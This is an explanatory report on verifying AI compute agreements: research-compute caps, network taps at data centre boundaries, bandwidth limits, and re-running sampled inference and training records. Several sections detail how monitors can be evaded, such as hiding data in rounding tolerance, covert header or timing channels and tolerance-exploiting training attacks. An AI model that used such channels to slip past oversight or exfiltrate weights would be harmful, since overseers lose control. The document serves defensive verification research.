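The table shows how long the missing chips would take to reach two legal thresholds and the estimated training compute of two OpenAI models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives all four figures.

| Point of comparison | FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold for safety evaluations | 10²⁵ | 6 days |
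| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 38 days |
| California SB 53 threshold for transparency and incident reporting | 10²⁶ | 58 days |

In a month, the missing chips could do five times the amount of training computation that brings a model under the EU's rules, and about half the amount that brings a developer under California's. A developer that secretly trained above either threshold could avoid the duties that law imposes, though neither law forbids such training. These estimates assume the chips run at about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is somewhat generous. At half that speed, they would still pass the EU threshold in 12 days.

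The same gap weakens a cap on research compute much less. Under a 15 percent cap, the developer can openly use 142,500 of its 950,000 declared chips for capabilities research. Adding the 50,000 hidden chips brings the total to 192,500, or 19 percent of all its chips. Research used 66 percent in the sample disclosure, so the developer has still cut its research compute by 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for an honest developer. Accounting that is too imprecise to enforce a limit on single training runs may therefore be precise enough to enforce a cap on research compute.

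### Caps on research compute

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" from recursive self-improvement by a year. They don't expect the delay alone to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

A percentage cap allows more computing power for research as a company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued, 15 percent of next year's computing power would equal 60 percent of this year's, which is close to the 66 percent in the sample disclosure. After a year, the company could use almost as much for research as it did before the cap. The parties could avoid this by lowering the percentage over time or capping the absolute amount.

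The main alternative to a cap on R&D compute is a deployment lag, like the 14-day delay that Anthropic has adopted for using new models in research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps similarly good or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits.

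A California bill introduced on 8 December, SB 27, takes this approach. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would impose both limits from 1 April 2027 on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

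Regulators could also set minimum shares for other uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used an economic model to study whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid AI progress was over. In Gan's simulations, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

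### Jobs that fit two categories

Safety research often advances capability. Safety researchers helped develop the practice of training models on human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, any work with a capability benefit counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much than too little, and they don't worry about jobs that use hardly any compute. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way and that companies couldn't escape by redescribing their work.

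If safety research counts towards the 15 percent cap, it uses chips that the company could use for its next model, and the company will probably favour the model. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of whatever they declare as safety research, with some approved exceptions, to avoid having to judge the research's purpose. A company that did capabilities research under this label would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum for safety research would start at around 5 percent of compute and rise later if the rule worked. However, safety researchers might avoid testing the company's real production code because it would leak, which would make their results less relevant. Any capability improvements they published would also help developers outside the agreement.

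Research done with a released model is hard to classify because an engineer's request for training code looks much like a customer's request for other code. Dean and Larsen's log separates the two by account, so an engineer could hide research by using a contractor's account. If the engineer uses a rival's model, the rival's disclosure lists the compute as serving customers, and neither company counts it as research. An engineer could also hide research in an account whose contract forbids the company to keep conversations, because the log contains no transcripts for those accounts.

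Synthetic data creates a similar loophole. An outside firm could pay to have a developer's model write millions of worked solutions to maths problems, then sell them back to the developer as training data. The developer would record the work as serving customers, so it would count toward a 70 percent minimum. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer traffic. Dean and Larsen would allow companies to train on the traffic but count the compute as capabilities research.

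The right category may also change later. If a company stores customer conversations in January and decides in June to train on them, its January disclosure was accurate but becomes wrong. The company should then correct the old figures, as businesses do when they restate their accounts.

### How much to publish

Lifland thinks auditors need to see how a company allocates its computing power, but the public doesn't strictly have to. Publishing it would still help, because companies could show one another that they were holding back. Dean and Larsen hope this would start a "race to the top" as evidence of risk grows.

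The drawback is that rivals would also learn from these disclosures. They can already estimate how many chips a company has, so they could use its research percentage to work out roughly how much compute it uses for research. Reports every two weeks might also reveal when a large training run began. Annual totals seem less sensitive, since MiniMax and Z.ai published their research compute spending and OpenAI published its power capacity. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could also publish each model's training compute right away, because they already know it. That would be a useful start but would leave out most of the experiments.

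A company could publish broad bands instead of exact figures, but a band of 10 to 20 percent would be useless for checking a 15 percent cap, because a company at 14 percent would look the same as one at 19 percent. Delaying the figures by three months would hide the start of a training run for that long, but it would also hide any breach of the cap.

As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could announce every two weeks whether the company was within the cap and exactly what percentage of its compute remained unexplained. That percentage reveals little about the company's products, and readers need it to judge how much to trust the rest of the result. The company could publish its compute allocation in bands each quarter and share job logs, sites and project details only with the auditor. This would drop Dean and Larsen's public project descriptions, except for safety research that the company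 had to publish anyway.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to make these disclosures in documents that carry penalties for false statements. Companies would start with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to something stronger, such as financial disclosures. SB 53's penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which would pay for the 50,000 missing chips for ten hours at $2 per chip-hour.

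## Tamper-evident records of data centre traffic

Weekly fingerprints of job logs don't stop a developer from writing false logs in the first place. To rule that out, the auditor needs a record that its own equipment makes while the chips are working. The cables at the edge of the data centre are a good place to make one, because customers' questions, training data and finished models normally pass through them. A device called a network tap can copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it.

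A copy of the traffic would contain customers' conversations and perhaps the developer's models, so the developer won't want the auditor to have it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes that the auditor receive only hashes of the traffic while the developer keeps the originals.

Suppose a developer declares that one of its data centres did nothing in May except serve customers, and in September the auditor doubts this. The auditor picks some of the hashes from May and asks for the data behind them. The developer fails the check if it has lost the data or supplies data that don't match. If the data match, a secure facility can re-run the work to check whether the declared model produces the same outputs, as the next section explains. If the developer had trained a secret model at the site and sent the weights out through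 the monitored cables, the record would contain hashes for a large amount of traffic that could not have come from answering customers.

### One packet's path through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues call their design a Secure Gateway Device. Data travels in packets, small blocks that each consist of a payload (the content) and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. A packet containing a customer's question to a chatbot would go through these steps:

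1. The packet reaches the data centre in encrypted form. Equipment at the edge decrypts it and passes it to the gateway device.
2. The device cleans the headers. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a sender could use them to carry a hidden message. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table of the changes so that the reply still reaches the right customer. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
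3. The device computes one hash over the payloads of a group of packets.
4. It sends the hash to the auditor over a separate optical fibre. The developer and the auditor each note when the hash arrives.
5. The packet continues to the chips, and the reply leaves through the same device. The developer stores the question and the reply, along with a note of which hashes cover them.

If the developer also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the developer has to keep the keys as well.

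The parties have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If the model writes a reply of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the developer has to supply both conversations. Covering fewer packets per hash means storing more hashes, but it reduces the work that has to be re-run to check each one. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, the auditor would have to re-run the whole month to check it.

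If very few packets are hashed together and the data contains nothing unpredictable, the auditor could also guess customers' conversations, since a model uses only about 200,000 different tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ combinations in a month, almost enough to guess any seven-token phrase if each token has about 1,000 plausible values. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing more packets together, and a group of 100 packets would solve the problem.

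### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

A device built by the auditor could leak the developer's secrets, and one built by the developer could produce false hashes. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but nobody knows how to make one that would satisfy two rival governments. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

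The gateway design relies on passive optical splitters instead. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused so that some of the light in one crosses into the other. A splitter has no electronics, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. One splitter sits on the fibre that carries hashes to the auditor and gives the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own stored data and would notice if the device had sent anything else.

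The device could still leak information through the timing of its signals, so the hashes also pass through a developer-controlled relay that forwards them on its own schedule. Another splitter after the relay lets the auditor's equipment check that the developer hasn't changed the hashes.

Whoever chose the random numbers for the headers could also use them to hide a message, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side's machine picks a number and sends the other a hash commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers. The combined number has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 1011 from the developer and 0110 from the auditor give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. The machines prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait for them. Both sides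 can check through splitters that the device used the right numbers.

A failed check can still be hard to interpret. Cankaya notes that the cause might be cheating, a software bug or a stray error in a chip. The record loses much of its deterrent effect if the developer can always blame a fault, but the agreement won't last long if the auditor treats every fault as a breach. The parties would need to measure how often checks fail when no one is cheating, and agree in advance on how to investigate failures.

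### Storage, delay and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate storage for a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that each token leaves in its own message of about 200 bytes, most of it formatting. In a year, that comes to

2 × 10⁸ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes,

or about 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the developer would spend about €22.5 million on drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. This is deliberately a high estimate. Sending several tokens per message, compressing the data and leaving out formatting that software can reconstruct could cut it by several orders of magnitude.

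Customers' privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the price of hard drives. The developer has to keep everything the hashes cover for as long as the agreement requires, but some customers' contracts forbid it from keeping their conversations. The developer would have to renegotiate those contracts or serve those customers from a site without these records, which would leave a gap in the records.

The device should add little delay. In one of the paper's examples, it holds packets for 10 milliseconds, while a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

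Nobody has shown that the complete device works. The paper is a specification, and it states that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans headers at that speed, and stock exchanges use taps to record trades. But the earlier header-cleaning devices had to satisfy only one owner. A later section covers pilots of related hardware.

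Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of one component, the hashing, on a 400-gigabit link. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with the smallest ones. A network processor, which would take up less space, reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo Design concludes that servers are probably too bulky for schemes that hash more than 10,000 links, which would need dedicated chips.

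Far fewer links cross a data centre's boundary than run inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a data centre with 200,000 chips serving customers exchanges at least 600 gigabits per second with the outside world, which would fit on two 400-gigabit links. Even with 100 times as much traffic, 150 links would be enough.

The choice of hash function still needs work. The functions that did best in Amodo Design's tests use a secret key. The developer would need this key to check what the device sends to the auditor, but might also be able to use it to construct false data that matched an old hash. BLAKE3, which works without a key, kept up with the traffic only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Amodo Design hasn't yet tested hashing on dedicated chips. It considers the most important open question to be exactly what the device should hash, since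 the developer has to be able to reproduce the same data later.

### What boundary records can miss

The design works only if the developer has no other way to get data out, because a developer with an unmonitored route could use it and still pass every check. Guards, cameras and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody adds a cable or a transmitter, and the cost estimates for taps leave out this physical security.

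Results could also leave inside permitted traffic. When an auditor re-runs a model's work, the outputs may differ slightly from the originals for innocent reasons, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, which the developer could use to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token. In a data centre with 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At 16 bits per hidden token, the developer could smuggle out about one token for every 160 that customers receive. This is a worst case in which every chip works at full capacity and the developer controls all the outputs, but it is still far too much for a scheme meant to stop models from leaving. In the paper's estimate, the other remaining channels are orders of magnitude smaller.

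More exact re-runs would shrink this capacity, so the value of the traffic record depends heavily on the methods in the next section. Cankaya guesses that strict rules could reduce the total to around 100 bits per second, so that a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to transmit. Nobody has tested that figure on real traffic, and Cankaya calls the question the most important unknown about relying on boundary taps alone.

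Even 100 bits per second would be enough to send out the results of some secret experiments, because a researcher needs only a few numbers to tell whether a new training method beats the old one. A boundary record is therefore much better at stopping a secretly trained model from leaving than at stopping secret research. This is a serious weakness for a cap on research compute, which has to cover experiments too. The device also does not limit hidden instructions coming in.

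Boundary records don't directly show what the chips computed. If customers' requests account for 60 percent of a site's capacity, auditors can't tell from the record whether the other 40 percent was idle or training a model that hasn't been sent off-site.

### Taps between the chips

Chips training a model together in a data centre constantly exchange data. Usually, groups of chips process different examples and then combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. A tap on the links between groups could capture some of this traffic, even if no results leave the site.

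Data centre links carry too much traffic to record all of it. Cankaya calculates that the links connecting a single group of 256 chips to others can carry about 205 terabits per second. The proposal is to put a splitter on every link and have an optical switch connect one randomly chosen splitter at a time to the recorder. At a sampling rate of 0.01 percent, the recorder would have to handle only about 20 gigabits per second. The developer couldn't predict which exchange the recorder would capture, and a captured set of gradients is distinctive enough for the auditor to check it against a declared training job.

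According to Baker and colleagues, tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, but taps further out would capture less traffic. Those outer taps miss more as manufacturers connect chips into larger groups. Nvidia's recent systems connect 72 chips in one rack with copper cables, which passive splitters can't tap. Google joins more than 9,000 of its chips into one "pod", and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place in such a pod without its traffic passing a tap between pods.

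Taps inside the data centre would also take longer to install. Covering the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, the world total that Cankaya uses for 2027, would require about 390,000 optical switches if each served 256 chips, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

The table compares the two kinds of tap with a simpler measure, a limit on how much data groups of chips can exchange. The costs are shares of the data centre's total cost and don't include physical security.

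| Measure | What it can show about training | What it can miss | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the boundary | Whether outgoing traffic matches declared work, so that a secretly trained model is harder to send out | Models that stay inside, short research results | Less than 0.01% |
| Taps between groups of chips | Whether sampled exchanges belong to a declared training job | Training within one group | About 0.2–1.5% |
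| Bandwidth limits between groups | That groups can't train a large model together at a practical speed | Training within one group, methods that need little communication | Very low for software; no firm estimate for a secure version |

### Limiting bandwidth instead of recording traffic

A bandwidth limit relies on training needing far more communication than inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. If each group of chips both sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it needs about 270 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to customers needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second for the text.

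The limit has to apply to traffic between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that training and inference both spread their work across the chips in a server or pod, so traffic within one may not show which is running.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four chips in two servers. Training produced 1 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while text inference produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchange updates much less often. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second still set off the alarm.

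The limit could block traffic instead of just triggering an alarm. The test model had 8 billion weights, so its gradients took up about 16 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, the servers would need almost four and a half hours to exchange them once, and a run of 400 steps with one exchange per step would take at least 74 days.

These results come from a very small system, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their software as "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the developer's own machines. They didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights. Both need less communication between groups, and reinforcement learning is important to how developers improve their models. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for it.

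Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter version. Each group would have only enough chips and memory to serve a current frontier model, and its connection to the outside would carry at most 1 gigabit per second. A router would assign customers' requests to groups at random to make it harder for groups to pass work to one another. Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long as usual, so a three-month run would take more than 87 years. With a 10-gigabit limit, the slowdown would be about 35 times. The company used a Claude model to produce these estimates and hasn't yet built the system or tried to defeat it. Developers would also have to move web searches and code execution out of the groups, and do their fine-tuning and much of their research elsewhere.

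The size of the groups matters at least as much as the bandwidth limit between them. By Lucid Computing's figures, a group of 72 recent Nvidia chips can perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful training operations per second. Without exchanging data with another group, it would take 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for safety evaluations. A pod of 9,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would take about two weeks, using the conversion rate from the previous section and the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100. A bandwidth limit around that pod would therefore do little to stop the training run.

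Lucid Computing presents its limit as a first stage before a system of taps and re-run computations. That order makes sense for data centres that only serve customers, because the auditor wouldn't need access to the developer's models or customers' conversations, and engineers could start with standard network equipment. But the limit can't show which model a group is running, so a developer could serve customers with a model that had never passed its safety tests. To catch that, the auditor would need a record of the traffic and a way to re-run some of the computations that produced it.

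## Re-running samples of recorded work

Recomputation means running recorded work again to see whether it gives the declared result. It can expose a false log even if the log matches its fingerprint. For example, if a developer uses an untested model to answer customers' questions but logs the approved one, an auditor who runs the approved model on the same questions will probably get different answers from those in the log.

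A check takes four steps:

1. The developer records each job's inputs, outputs, model version, code and settings, and gives the auditor fingerprints of the records.
2. Once the developer can no longer change the records, the auditor draws some of them at random.
3. The developer sends the data behind those records to a secure facility, which confirms that they match the fingerprints and runs the jobs again.
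4. The facility compares the new results with the recorded ones and tells the auditor which jobs matched.

If the developer knew in advance which records would be sampled, it could make only those records accurate. The auditor shouldn't choose the sample either, because it could target a particular customer's conversations. The two sides could generate the random numbers jointly, as in the gateway design.

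Both sides also have to trust the facility. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" small enough for both sides to guard. The chips are the hardest part to trust. Using the same kind of chip as the developer gives the closest match, but that chip could contain a backdoor. As a cross-check, the developer could convert its code to run on chips the auditor trusts, and the results should be approximately equal. The auditor could also simulate the developer's chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real ones.

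Few proposals rely on recomputation so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes recomputation and would require countries to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors couldn't verify well enough.

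### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false, and re-running a false record always exposes it. One random check misses the falsification with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1 percent of records are false. The chance that every check misses the false records is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the auditor catches the developer about 96 percent of the time. If only 0.01 percent of records are false, the auditor catches the developer only about 27 percent of the time with 3,200 checks, and needs about 30,000 to reach 95 percent. When the fraction of false records, *p*, is small, a 95 percent chance of catching the developer takes about 3/*p* checks.

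The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. If each record is a reply of 500 tokens, the facility has to process 1.6 million tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the computing might cost around $10, far less than building and guarding the facility would.

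For a limit on large training runs, the auditor may not need that many checks. If a developer has a million chips and every record represents the same amount of computing, 0.1 percent of the records covers the work of 1,000 chips. Those chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If false records covered the work of 50,000 chips, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record with 59 checks.

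Records differ in size. One false training job could hide more computing than a million false conversations, and an auditor that drew records with equal probability would probably miss it. The auditor should therefore draw each record with a probability proportional to the computing it declares. A false job that accounts for 5 percent of all declared computing then has a 5 percent chance of being picked in each draw, even if it is one record among millions.

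The facility should also time the work it re-runs, because a developer could declare 10,000 chip-hours for a job that needs 6,000 and use the other 4,000 for something else. The re-run results would still match the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed.

The same formula gives the chance of a false alarm, which rises with the number of checks. If honest work fails a check 0.1 percent of the time, an honest developer that faces 3,200 checks has about a 96 percent chance of failing at least one. The auditor therefore needs a very reliable way to compare results.

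### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it gets 1.004 after each addition, rounds that down to 1.00 both times, and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

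AI chips perform huge numbers of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is processing together. The results differ only slightly, but that can change which word a model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked its highest-scoring token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeating the same job with the same random numbers gave different tokens in four of 20 attempts.

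Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the calculations. If the facility also used the same chips and software as the developer, it could require an exact match. But large services often run on several kinds of chips and change their software to save money. The auditor then has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer could use to hide data in the replies or to serve a slightly cheaper version of the approved model.

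### Checking a model's replies

A model scores every candidate for the next token. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate them.

Suppose "blue" has the highest total, 5.30, and "grey" has 5.28. A small rounding difference could easily reverse their order, so the auditor shouldn't worry if the developer recorded "grey". But if the recorded word has a total of 3.10, rounding is very unlikely to be the reason. DiFR, a method developed by Karvonen and colleagues, measures the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total, and averages it over many tokens.

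The auditor feeds the recorded reply into the model and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position. If the auditor generated a new reply instead, one different token would make the rest impossible to compare. Checking the recorded reply is also typically three to five times as fast as generating one, because the model can process all the positions at once.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the re-run used the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. DiFR could distinguish each model almost perfectly from a cheaper version with weights compressed to 4 bits each, in the best case after 300 tokens. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The developer has to keep its seeds but does no extra computing.

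When the honest runs of the 30-billion-weight model came from a mixture of chips, DiFR's basic score could no longer distinguish the smallest changes from ordinary variation. The score worked again when the auditor used the same chips and software as the developer, which is a good reason to equip the facility with them despite the risk of backdoors.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect the 4-bit model from two tokens. However, the developer has to save those records, and they don't show that the model wrote the text, because a developer could write any reply, run the approved model on it, and save genuine records.

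*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) calculates how much data someone could smuggle out within the tolerance. A position where the auditor would accept only one token can't carry a message, and a position where it would accept either of two can carry at most one bit. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the paper's method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the replies could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days.

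This limit assumes that nobody can alter the logs or predict which replies the auditor will check, and that the developer has no other way to send data out. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is given as below 1 percent in the paper's abstract and 0.01 percent in its introduction. For a million tokens, the first figure means fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second means about 100.

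In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that honest re-runs of four models differed in only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens, but that 41 to 87 percent of replies contained at least one difference. They also tested an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous, and it went off in nearly every honest series of 250 replies. The test shows only that this simple rule doesn't work, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left each security team to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens.

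Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over many replies and give more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. Their method has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that honest traffic stays similar to the traffic they calibrated it on. It took a median of 6 to 14 replies to catch attackers who didn't know the seed. Attackers who knew the seed could sometimes leak a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 replies without setting off the alarm.

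A developer that runs its own servers would normally know the seed, so an auditor has to plan for the harder case. At 0.03 bits per token, the previous section's data centre, with 200,000 busy chips, could send out a one-terabyte model in about eight days. By then the auditor would have far more than 250 replies to examine, but the study doesn't show whether that would be enough. The tests also all used fairly small models and ordinary text generation. Many commercial services speed up their models by having a smaller one draft the text, and the auditor would have to adapt the method to each such system.

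### Replaying part of a training run

Repeating a training run takes far longer than repeating a reply, so the auditor checks only short segments of it. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of anything else it needs to resume training. It also records the code, settings, random seeds and order of the training data. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints. The facility then starts from the earlier one, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later one.

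Each segment must begin with the checkpoint that ended the previous one, the first must begin with the declared starting weights, and the last must end with the model the developer actually uses. Otherwise the developer could submit genuine segments from an unrelated run.

Re-running samples of recorded work would fill a large gap in current rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

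The idea dates from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme in which an auditor replays selected training steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. Shavit's 2023 design for limiting large training runs uses a similar record, called a training transcript. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and the developer would have to produce a transcript showing how it had trained those weights.

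Researchers have since found ways to cheat Proof-of-Learning. It measures the difference between the recorded and re-run results as a single distance, and the limit on that distance has to be high enough to allow for rounding error. A developer can make harmful changes that stay within the limit. Longer segments accumulate more rounding error, so they need a higher limit, which leaves more room for such changes. In one series of tests on a small Qwen model, the share of attacks that passed a version of this check rose from zero to 100 percent as the segments grew from one step to 2,000.

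Shorter segments require more checkpoints. The table shows this for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 69 million chip-hours. It assumes 100,000 steps, 10 terabytes per checkpoint and the same hard drive prices as in the previous section. The last column shows how long a facility with 1,000 chips would need for 59 checks, which give a 95 percent chance of catching the developer if 5 percent of the segments are false.

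| Developer saves a checkpoint | Storage | Cost of drives | Chip-hours per segment | Time for 59 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 petabytes | €18 million | 690 | 2 days |
| Every 10 steps | 100 petabytes | €1.8 million | 6,900 | 17 days |
| Every 100 steps | 10 petabytes | €180,000 | 69,000 | 170 days |

At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $138 million, so saving a checkpoint every ten steps looks affordable. Saving one every 100 steps would cut storage costs, but the checks would take almost twice as long as the training run.

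### OVIG and AFTUNE

Two systems from 2026 try to reduce the computation that replay requires and make it harder to cheat. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. After replaying a segment, the auditor uses the same data to calculate the gradients at its own end point and at the developer's. It then compares the whole spread of differences between them with the spread that honest runs produce on different chips. A large change to a few weights, which an average could hide, should therefore stand out. The comparison tolerated the variation between honest runs on ten kinds of chips from Nvidia and AMD.

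To test OVIG, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 training segments and checked all 1,000. They tried four kinds of cheating, including skipping a tenth of the data and using less precise arithmetic than declared. OVIG caught every altered segment and rejected no honest ones. It also stopped a more sophisticated attack designed to stay within its tolerance. That attack had got past each of the three older methods in at least one test.

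In other tests, Su and colleagues used a tolerance calibrated for one training setup to check a different one. OVIG then wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of honest segments on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case. An honest developer facing 25 checks would have about a 1 percent chance of failing at least one at the average rate, and a 24 percent chance at the worst-case rate. An agreement should therefore require a second replay before anyone treats a failed check as a breach.

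Having a committee of five verifiers check 5 percent of a million-step run, in segments of 2,000 steps, added 14.3 percent to the computation. The developer had to store about 46 gibibytes of evidence, whereas saving every step would have required about 91 tebibytes.

The perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the auditor opens. A run of a million steps has 500 segments of 2,000 steps each, and the auditor opens 25. If a fifth of the segments are false, the auditor has a better than 99 percent chance of opening at least one of those. If only one is false, the chance is 5 percent. Su and colleagues found that tampering with 100 steps of a 10,000-step run was enough to plant a chosen error while changing the model's overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large amounts of false training than a small, deliberate change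 to a model. To deter such changes, OVIG requires the developer to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails a check. In an agreement between AI companies, a large penalty could do the same.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a method that lets an outsider check a model's training without seeing the model's weights. The training is divided into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The developer saves the numbers that pass between blocks and gives the auditor digital fingerprints of them. The auditor later chooses some blocks to be recalculated in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor on the developer's side, which reports only the result. A block can be small enough to fit in the enclave even if the whole model is not.

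AFTUNE lengthened training by 11 to 36 percent on two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. It stored 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 64 terabytes at the low end. Checking one block took 21 to 122 seconds.

Jin and colleagues calculate that if a developer tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the auditor checks ten, the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of finding the tampering. They prefer that the auditor start checking after the developer has handed over all its fingerprints, because checks during training could reveal which blocks the auditor tends to choose.

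AFTUNE can also check a model's replies, but not with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is common in AI. The rounding errors were so large that an attacker could exploit the tolerance needed to allow for them. Switching to 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but would make a commercial service slower and more expensive to run.

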